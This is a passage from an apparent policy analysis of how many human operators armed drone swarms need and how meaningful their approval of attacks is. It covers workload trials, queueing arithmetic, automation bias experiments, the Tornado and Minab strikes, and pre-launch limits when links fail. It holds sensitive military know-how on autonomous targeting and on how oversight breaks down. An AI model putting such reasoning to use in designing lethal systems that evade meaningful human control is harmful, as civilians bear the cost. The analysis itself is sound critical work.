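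Adams and colleagues estimated the operator's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. An algorithm produced an estimate every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that level. The operators were overloaded at some point in eight of the shifts, but never for longer than four and a quarter minutes at a stretch. Because of rain, four of the 12 shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

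Operators were overloaded more often at some times than the average suggests. On 16 November the team had important visitors and tried to keep as many as possible of its 91 physical vehicles moving. Many blocked each other near the launch area. Operators normally let the vehicles resolve this themselves, but with visitors watching, the one on duty stepped in early and gave new orders to large groups, which caused more blockages. During those 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with under 5 per cent for the rest of the shift.

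The longest period of overload came the next day, when very few vehicles were flying. The radio network kept failing, and the team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles while the operator struggled to get orders through, so the number of vehicles can't have been the main cause. If a force based its number of operators on days when the network was reliable, it would have too few when an enemy jammed the network.

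The operators' accounts also suggest that the work depended less on the number of vehicles than on whether they could trust the software to handle them. One operator felt "red lined" when unreliable automatic selection meant picking every vehicle by hand. On one shift, this operator had to launch only the simulated aircraft from a mix of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion, the team kept giving orders although the reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, which the operator described as "flying blind".

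The workload figures are uncertain, partly because they come from only two operators. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week, so they would probably outperform a newly trained soldier. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload and instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. The estimates therefore could not show peaks in visual workload, although the job depended heavily on sight. Stress, however, raises the heart rate, which probably made the operators' physical workload look higher than it was, and they generally rated their own workload below the algorithm's estimate.

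The figure of 100 also needs explanation. On the day the visitors came, one operator deployed 103 different vehicles, including simulated ones that joined after the visitors had left. The next day, one operator had more than 100 vehicles working at the same time, but all were simulated. Adams said in the interview that the team had deployed over a hundred at the same time during the exercise. In the largest shift, the team deployed 110 of its 190 available vehicles (140 physical and 50 simulated), but used two operators.

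That shift was an unplanned test of adding a second operator. The two divided the town between them, and one said this lowered the workload. The other felt busier, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. Doubling the operators therefore does not necessarily halve each one's work. Adams and colleagues had sensor data only for the operator who found it easier.

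The operator also relied on other team members, who changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the computer that passed on orders, and told the operator which tasks to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, lists five roles for the human team. Its operator turned the mission plan into orders, while a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots, and could take over a robot that had problems. This relieves the operator of much of the work that the fan-out formula counts. The division of labour may be sensible, but any calculation of how many people a swarm needs should still include the engineer.

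DARPA used printed square codes to represent enemies, civilians, explosives and clues, and the software looked up each code in a table, so the robots did not have to recognise real targets. Adams and colleagues expect that a system that had to recognise real objects, and sometimes made mistakes, might increase the operator's workload, as might live video. In earlier exercises the team had found video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and the vehicles often lost contact. The trials are therefore good evidence that one trained person can keep a large swarm working in a town, but the operators did not have to tell fighters from bystanders.

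### When the swarm changes size

In combat a swarm will lose drones and may gain replacements, so the operator's task changes mid-mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people react to changes in swarm size. They recruited 34 members of the public online, 16 for a study of small changes and 18 for a study of large ones. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In every clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

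In the first study, the swarms had between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with people who had seen no change, those who had just seen a slightly larger swarm tended to rate the same clip as harder work, and those who had just seen a slightly smaller one tended to find it easier. These small changes made little difference to how often people named the right colour.

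The second study used swarms of 8 to 24 drones and changed their size by up to 16 drones at a time. When the number jumped by eight or more, the earlier effect on workload disappeared, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to a kind of mental reset. Accuracy now fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

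Fan-out depends only on the current neglect, interaction and waiting times, so it cannot account for this kind of history. If the effect carries over to real missions, an operator who loses drones one at a time will not feel the full relief of having fewer to watch, at least not immediately. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually, which seems sensible. They also suggest that a large change might "shock" an operator out of the leftover workload. That idea is doubtful for an armed swarm, given the panic some people reported.

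The study is modest evidence of how many drones people can command, and better evidence of how well they keep track of moving dots. The participants watched but gave no orders, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Real software could also usually report a missing drone by itself.

### The British trials

The Blue Bear project, announced in 2019, ended with two weeks of flying at RAF Spadeadam in Cumbria. In January 2021 Dstl reported that three operators had managed a swarm of 20 fixed-wing drones from a mobile command post. The drones were of five types and carried six kinds of payload. They worked together beyond the operators' sight and made more than 220 sorties over the fortnight.

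That is just under seven drones per operator. The competition originally aimed for more than 20, but these operators were also analysing what the payloads collected. Managing a mixed group of aircraft while doing that is harder than watching identical drones fly in formation.

Dstl's announcement contains no figures for the operators' workload, their mistakes or how often they had to step in. It also omits how the three divided the work and how many other people launched, recovered and repaired the drones. The total of 220 sorties is hard to interpret because Dstl did not specify how many drones usually flew together. If all 20 had flown every time, it would amount to 11 flights of the whole swarm. The lack of detail about the operators is understandable in a feasibility trial, but it means that no published measurement supports the 2019 promise of a lower mental load.

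A later trial on Salisbury Plain had fewer machines per operator. The UK government's *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations*, from June 2025, reports that one operator in a crewed vehicle controlled a drone and two uncrewed ground vehicles. Software on the three machines detected and classified possible threats and reported them to the operator. Thales designed the trial for Dstl, which plans to try the same approach with swarms of reconnaissance drones.

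The government's main claim for the trial was that soldiers could control air and ground machines from inside a crewed vehicle, using a common technical standard that NATO has also adopted, so three vehicles per operator is not a step backwards from seven. An operator there may have to cope with noise, movement and little room, though the government did not describe the conditions. It also gave no figures for workload, for threats the software missed or for harmless objects the software classified as threats, and it did not say whether the operator checked the classifications. The trial came closer than Spadeadam to choosing targets, but the published account doesn't show how well the operator or the software did this.

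### What a ratio shows

The ratios from the tests in which people gave orders differ widely, and so do the things the organisers measured.

| Test | Operators | Vehicles | Vehicles per operator | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell, simulation | 1 | 4 | 4 | How long drones waited for help |
| OFFSET, 16 November 2021 | 1 | 103, some simulated | 103 | Estimated workload |
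| OFFSET, 18 November 2021 | 2 | 110, some simulated | 55 | Estimated workload of one operator |
| RAF Spadeadam, announced 2021 | 3 | 20 | About 7 | Numbers of drones, operators and sorties |
| Salisbury Plain, announced 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | That one person could control all three from a crewed vehicle |

These results should not be ranked against each other because the operators did different work. The OFFSET operators could supervise a hundred vehicles because software chose the routes and read the codes, and other people kept the machines running. The people in the simulation had four drones, but most of them had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. Each ratio records only how many vehicles particular people kept at work on one task, in one set of conditions. Without a measure of how well they did the task, we cannot tell whether that number was a good one even for those conditions.

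Keeping drones in the air and on task is still an achievement, and operators need it before they can do anything harder. An operator who has to prevent collisions has no time to study a picture of a possible target. Once software takes over the flying, the force can use the operator's freed attention to supervise more drones, which is the purpose of operator reduction, or to give each decision more time, but more of one leaves less for the other.

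Judging what drones may attack is a separate task with its own fan-out. In the earlier example of an armed swarm, one operator could properly examine the proposals of only five drones, however well they flew. A swarm of 20 would therefore need four operators working without pause, or six if each was to be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time. Three operators managed 20 unarmed drones at Spadeadam, but on these figures three would be too few to judge targets for 20 armed ones.

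## Approving each attack when targets outnumber people

A force with too few people to judge every target properly can still have a person approve every attack by giving each decision less time or letting one decision cover several targets. It can also let the drones attack unless somebody objects. An official could describe any of these arrangements as human control, but how much the person really decides depends on what they know and on what happens when they are too busy to answer.

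### Three forms of approval

A target nomination is the machine's proposal to attack an object it has detected. A reviewer, who may also be the swarm's operator, can handle nominations in three ways.

| Form | What the reviewer must know | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | What the object is, whether the rules allow an attack on it, and who is nearby | The drone does not attack |
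| Group approval | The same for every member of the group, and what the drones will do if the group changes | Nothing happens before approval; after it, all the attacks go ahead |
| Veto within a time limit | The same as for individual approval, and how much time is left | The drone attacks |

Individual approval is the safest of these for bystanders when the reviewer is overloaded, because no attack happens if nobody answers a nomination. However, the force may lose the chance to hit a tank.

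With group approval, a reviewer might approve an attack on a column of eight military lorries in one decision. If a bus then joins the road behind the last lorry, it is safe if the software has fixed on those eight vehicles, but it could be attacked if the software has defined the group as "vehicles on this road". The reviewer needs to know which definition applies before approving the attack. Even so, the reviewer can see an actual column, unlike a commander who gives one approval at launch for whatever the swarm may find later.

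A reviewer needs to know as much to veto an attack as to approve one, but under a veto system the drone attacks unless the reviewer objects. It therefore fires if the reviewer is distracted or the radio link has failed, just as it would if the reviewer had studied the target and agreed. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the operator had 30 seconds to object. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, a reviewer with that time limit could not finish checking even one nominated target before the drone fired.

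### How the queue forms

In an illustrative case, 20 drones each nominate a target every ten minutes, making two nominations a minute in total. One reviewer needs 45 seconds for each, compared with the two minutes assumed in the earlier valley example, and so clears about 1.33 a minute. After half an hour, the drones have made 60 nominations, the reviewer has dealt with 40, and 20 are waiting.

The reviewer will not reach the last nomination in the queue for another 15 minutes. In that time, a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres, and people may have gathered around a parked one. So either the drone has to stop searching and keep watching the lorry, or the reviewer has to decide from an old picture.

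The force has three options, and the most obvious is to add reviewers. Two could clear 2.67 nominations a minute, which is enough on average, but they would be busy 75 per cent of the time, slightly above the level at which people in earlier studies began to perform worse. Three could clear four a minute and would be busy half the time, leaving some slack for when several drones find something at once. But the force would then need three people to judge targets as well as whoever directs the swarm, and would lose much of the reduction in staff that made the swarm attractive.

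Armies have greatly reduced the staff who work on targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, performed comparably to a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This saves labor in finding and processing targets, but the comparison does not show how many wrong targets those 20 people would catch.

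The force can also reduce the number of nominations. If three drones report the same lorry, software can merge the reports with little downside. To cut further, the force has to raise the confidence threshold for nominating a target, and matching one reviewer's pace would mean holding back a third of the nominations. Those would include both tractors and tanks, but nobody would know the proportion because the reviewer never sees them.

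The easiest solution, at least on paper, is to spend less time on each decision. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds per nomination keeps up but never pauses. To be busy only 70 per cent of the time, the reviewer would have to decide in 21 seconds. Group approval can reduce the time per vehicle in much the same way, but less visibly. If the vehicles come in groups of four and the reviewer spends 90 seconds on each group, the queue disappears, but each vehicle gets about 22 seconds.

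It is uncertain how long reviewers take in actual wars. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told reporters that the army had approved people for attack after about 20 seconds' thought, on the recommendation of a system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejected the report's figures as baseless, and Kahn and colleagues think the account of decisions in seconds was probably wrong. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, argues that an army needs a stated procedure for approving such targets whether or not the 20-second figure is right. An army does need one, but whether it can work depends a good deal on how long reviewers take.

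In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that people who supervise weapons by holding a veto end up rubber-stamping the machine's actions. The group wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The rule would outlaw the worst designs, such as those with a one-second veto window. But the reviewer in the example needs nine times as long as the rule guarantees, and a manufacturer could comply and still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

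### What review does to mistakes

Suppose that 5 of every 100 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. The reviewer then stops three wrong attacks and approves two. The swarm makes 100 nominations in 50 minutes, so the reviewer approves a little over two wrong attacks an hour, each with a person's approval on record. If the reviewer rushes and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, four of the five wrong attacks are approved.

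The form of approval also affects the number of wrong attacks, even if the reviewer works equally hard and equally well. In the half-hour example, one reviewer could check only 40 of 60 nominations. Those 40 would contain two errors on average, of which the reviewer would miss 0.8. With individual approval, the other 20 nominations would wait. With a veto, and a time limit long enough for the reviewer to check 40, the drones would attack the other 20 unchecked, which would add one more wrong attack on average, for a total of 1.8.

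*The Cove*'s article suggests requiring a second reviewer for attacks above a set level of risk. If each person independently catches 60 per cent of the errors, only 0.8 of the five get past both. The benefit is smaller if both look at the same blurred picture, because they will tend to miss the same things. If the error lies in the data behind the picture, neither may be able to find it.

Reviewers also reject real targets. A reviewer who wrongly rejected a tenth of the 95 correct nominations would spare nine or ten tanks, which might then fire on the reviewer's own side. A commander will probably hear about those tanks sooner than about a mistaken attack in a place no soldier visits, so reviewers will likely face pressure to approve.

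### How people judge a machine's advice

The 60 per cent in the example is an assumption, and researchers have reasons to think the real share could be well below what a person working alone would catch. People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and they lose track of a process when they only watch it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated the second effect in 1995 with a navigation task in which people made decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left more to the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because people had gone from working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. The loss was smaller when people kept more control. A task on a screen is far from a battlefield, but the result is a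 reason to prefer individual approval to a veto. It is also a warning about individual approval, since a person who approves attacks routinely for hours can become passive in the same way.

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting is reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's or the enemy's. Participants could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

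Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI might make them more inclined to follow an AI's advice.

However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The participants were also bad at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 out of 5, while guessing at random would have averaged 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take anyone's advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people behave when they find a task very hard than of how trained reviewers would behave.

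In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken it earlier. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians 52 per cent. For the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to prove the AI wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that wrong advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI.

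This is encouraging about training, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. The rates also appear to cover every round with wrong advice, including those where the participant had already made the same mistake and so had no correct answer to change. If so, the advice overturned a larger share of correct answers than these rates suggest.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials. But judging by the number of trials, this count also seems to include participants who already agreed with the AI, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

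Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was labelled as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when it was labelled as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. On a real mission, a record of testing would be informative only if the tests resembled the mission.

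The cadets had an easier job than a person reviewing a swarm's targets. They did only ten rounds, while the reviewer judges two nominations a minute for hours. They also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas the reviewer sees the machine's answer from the start.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an automatic radio challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no reply, and fired. They had about one minute to decide,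 and they followed their rules of engagement.

The crew were in the loop, since they launched the missile. They also had more time than the 45 seconds in the example above, and only one target to think about. But they had no way to find out that the symbol was wrong.

The inquiry traced this to other people's earlier decisions. The criteria in the Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and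 could not see the wider airspace.

The inquiry also found that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. In principle, there would be no attack if the crew did nothing, but their training had taught them that doing nothing might get them killed.

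That makes the case an imperfect guide to swarms. A crew who believe a missile is coming at them have a much better reason to hurry than someone reviewing a parked lorry. Trust in the machine was also only part of the cause. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that a working identification system on the Tornado would have prevented the attack. But the inquiry shows that a person can approve an individual attack, within the rules and with time to think, and add almost nothing to the machine's judgement.

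### Target review and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, although the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September. The strike used cruise missiles, not a drone swarm, but it is relevant here because the target was one of a great many that people had to review.

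The school had once been part of a naval base. Satellite pictures examined for a Washington Post report, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show that a wall has separated the two since 2015 and that separate entrances followed soon afterwards. The targeting data were older, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the preliminary inquiry blamed an outdated code in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records.

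An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, according to US reporting summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A reviewer who opened the file would therefore have found a military site. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite pictures.

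Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human one. By September, US media were reporting that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI, old imagery and poor intelligence. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

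These accounts are compatible. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and he may well be right. A person can make the final decision assuming that the software has checked the file, even though the software's maker considers checking it to be someone else's job.

It is harder to establish whether the number of targets contributed. Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that staff had added hundreds of locations to the target lists in the preceding weeks, though it was unclear whether the school was among them. The most direct evidence comes from three people who told CNN that the targeting platform had built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials bypassed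 them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That suggests hurry, but the sources are anonymous. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but they were still unpublished in late October.

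The number of targets could still matter. If a force had 1,000 files to review, spending 45 seconds on each would take twelve and a half hours of work, which 13 people could finish in an hour. None of them would have spotted this mistake, because the file looked fine. Obtaining recent pictures of each site and comparing them with old ones might take an hour per target, or 125 people working an eight-hour day. That check would have saved the school, but it is the kind a force in a hurry is most likely to skip.

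### Whether better displays restore judgement

Designers often reply that the problem is bad screens, and that a reviewer with good information could decide quickly and well. This is surely true of some mistakes. A Patriot display that showed the Tornado descending along a normal route to a friendly airfield might have saved the aircraft.

If the CNN report is accurate, the Minab case suggests that warnings have a limit, because people proceeded despite them. Software can easily raise an alert, but a reviewer needs time to investigate it, and a reviewer with a queue has none. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that compares satellite pictures of every site could well catch a new wall or a football pitch that no reviewer would have had time to look for. But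 staff would then be relying on another machine, and they would need to know what it does not check.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could make misplaced trust more likely. A swarm's software could encourage independent checking by showing the picture without a label and having the reviewer identify what it shows, as in the aircraft experiments, before revealing its own answer. If this raised the time for each nomination from 45 seconds to 90, three reviewers could only just keep up with 20 drones, and with no slack the queue would return.

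The same difficulty arises in *The Cove*'s article. In its scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to approve an attack recommended by a partner country's AI, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the target can be identified as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. That is the right question, but five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each, so the officer can answer it only if somebody has already gathered the evidence.

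Filtering is more promising, because the reviewer spends longer on the nominations the software is least sure about. Suppose the software marks 20 of the same 100 nominations as doubtful. The reviewer spends two minutes on each of those and 15 seconds on each of the other 80, which takes an hour in total, compared with 75 minutes before. Suppose also that the longer look catches 90 per cent of errors and the shorter one 20 per cent. If four of the five errors are among the doubtful 20, the reviewer approves 1.2 wrong attacks on average, instead of two. But if the software is confidently wrong and four of the errors are among the other 80, the reviewer approves 3.3, more than if every nomination had received equal time.

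Which of these happens depends on whether the software's confidence is lower when it is wrong. With a recogniser like the earlier wolf classifier, it would not be. Randomly checking some of the confident nominations would help reveal this problem, but would take a few more minutes.

### Whether machines err less than hurried people

If reviewers are this fallible, a force might do better to leave the decision to the machine. Tired people make mistakes that software does not, and people sometimes overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly rejected that identification.

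The argument has some force. Software that made only one wrong nomination in 100 would cause fewer wrong attacks with no reviewer than the software in the example causes with a fairly good reviewer. A force that can afford either better recognition software or another reviewer should sometimes buy the software.

Removing the reviewer could still increase the number of wrong attacks. In the example, the machine would make five wrong attacks alone and two with a reviewer, even if the reviewer, working alone, would have made ten. A reviewer who can only reject nominations cannot add to the machine's wrong attacks. The drawback is that the reviewer also rejects some real targets. The Vincennes crew could do more harm because they could attack something the machine had not proposed, so that case may support limiting people's power to start attacks rather than their power to stop them.

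Better software may, however, make its reviewer worse at catching errors. A 2016 review of experiments by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Somebody who has seen 500 correct nominations in a row will not look hard at the next. The better software could still be the right choice overall, but a force should not assume that a reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors when five nominations in 100 were wrong will catch the same share when only one in 100 is.

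The available evidence from actual attacks gives little support to the claim that machines make fewer mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm had increased and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase may have other causes, such as more strikes or riskier ones, so it does not show that the software was at fault. The Patriot's record does not favour the machine over its crew either, because the machine made the wrong classification.

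Both error rates are measurable in principle, for instance by planting known mistakes among the nominations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such measurements, a force that has seen a hurried reviewer make mistakes and replaces that person with software does not yet know how often the software fails.

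## Control set before launch, when the radio link may fail

Operators need a radio link to review a swarm's targets during a mission. If the link fails, nobody can approve a target, veto an attack or recall the drones, however many operators there are. People then control only what they set before launch, such as where the drones may go, what they may attack, when their permission expires and what they do if they lose contact.

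### How an operator loses the veto

Jamming fills a radio link with noise, so the drone stops receiving orders and the operator may lose the drone's camera feed. Distance and hills can also cut the link. A veto can also arrive too late because of delay. If a picture takes two seconds to reach the operator and the reply takes two more, even an instant veto reaches the drone four seconds after it sent the picture, too late to stop a strike at three seconds.

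A force may also switch the link off on purpose, because transmitting can give away a drone's position, or the link's provider may restrict it. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American satellite service, took effect across all Ukrainian-controlled territory. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, passes on a report that after three days every mission using the service had failed.

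A long-range drone can keep its radio link. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian attack drones that carry cameras as far as Kyiv and form a mesh network, in which drones relay signals for each other. British planners could use relays too, but could not rely on them against an enemy trying to break them.

### What drones in Ukraine do without a link

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, included a plan for lost radio links. Its 117 drones attacked four Russian airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft, according to SSU's *June 1, 2025*, a statement from Ukraine's security service. Vasyl Malyuk, who led the operation, said that each operator had a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain around it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The security service said that some drones lost their signal on the way and used artificial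 intelligence to continue along a planned route. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) also credits autopilot software with keeping drones on course when their pilots temporarily lost contact. Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, thinks operators probably steered the drones by hand near their targets.

In these accounts, a person had already decided to attack a particular bomber, and the software mostly kept the attack going when the link dropped. Parked bombers are also about the easiest targets for such a plan, because they remain military targets for the whole flight and few civilians are near them. The accounts do not establish how many drones, if any, finished an attack without a pilot, so Spiderweb is better evidence that drones can keep flying when the link is lost than that they can choose targets without it.

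Real swarms were still rare in Ukraine in late 2026, although people routinely call any large attack by Russian Shahed drones a swarm, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a method that Ukrainian units do use, a form of single operator, multi-platform control. An operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and cargo drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the method, though other changes may have helped. The operator takes over when a mistake would matter most, but can do so only if the radio link is working at that point.

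Russia and Ukraine are both experimenting with armed drones that choose their own targets, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Previously, both had used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Ukraine is testing the new drones in occupied Crimea, and Ukrainian officials believe that Russia has been testing its own in Zaporizhzhia since May.

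On 6 July one of the Russian drones killed three people near a petrol station in that city. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything, and it had no antenna through which an operator could have reached it. Ukrainian investigators believe that somebody programmed the petrol station as its destination and left the software to find the final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks. The attack was therefore limited by place and target type, but neither limit protected the people nearby.

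Much of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the same small computer in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people. The computer costs a few hundred dollars, so a force does not need a large budget to build a drone that attacks without a link. Its maker, Nvidia, does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it is available through resale markets. By December, according to a later issue of Kryzhanivska's newsletter, some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets with no operator, and drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv.

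### Limits that work without a link

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of what people can settle in advance. The joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes three kinds of control: people can limit what the weapon does, control the surroundings in which they use it, for instance by keeping civilians out, and supervise it while it operates. Supervision needs a radio link, so if the link fails, only the first two kinds of control remain.

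A limit on area keeps a swarm searching for targets in a valley out of the town beyond it. The limit does not protect a farm inside the valley unless the planners mark the farm as off limits, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest for schools and hospitals. It also fails if a drone miscalculates its position, which jamming can cause. This may have happened to the drones that hit Latvia in May 2026.

A time limit prevents attacks based on old information, but it cannot correct anything the planners had wrong at launch or protect people who enter the area before the limit expires.

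Limiting the type of target, for example to tanks, can keep a drone from attacking a bus, provided its software can tell the two apart. Boulanin and colleagues see less risk in targets that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because they remain military objects throughout the mission. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, which a drone cannot determine from the bridge's shape. Limiting the type of target also does not protect civilians standing beside a tank, even when the software identifies the tank correctly.

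A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault that all the drones share. If the software mistakes tractors for tanks, a swarm of 20 drones with a cap of three attacks can destroy at most three tractors. The cap does not make any of the attacks more likely to be right. It is also hard to enforce once the drones lose contact with each other, because none of them can count the others' attacks. Planners could avoid this problem by giving only three of the drones permission to attack and using the rest to search.

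They also have to decide what an armed drone does when it loses contact.

| On losing contact, the drone | Error this prevents | Error this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | An attack that nobody can stop | The enemy can send the swarm home by jamming it, and the drones may lead the enemy to their base |
| Waits in the air | Giving up the mission over a short break in contact | The battery runs down, so the drone still needs a second instruction |
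| Lands | A crash when the power runs out | Explosives lie where a child or an enemy soldier may find them |
| Continues | A failed mission whenever the enemy jams the link | The drone attacks although the situation has changed |

Planners can combine these instructions, for example by having the drones wait two minutes and then return. They can also let a drone keep searching but forbid it to attack, so that it brings back a record of what it found.

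Russian drones over Kyiv show how dangerous the instruction to continue can be. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that under jamming the standard program keeps a drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program makes it strike anywhere. Vlasti, a Ukrainian news site, took his explanation from the Financial Times. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. Jamming a drone over a city may therefore change only which building it hits.

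In 2021 the ICRC proposed rules that would make several of these limits compulsory. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Operators cannot do this once they have lost contact with a swarm, so a force that expected to lose contact would have trouble justifying the mission under the ICRC's position.

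### A swarm cleared at noon

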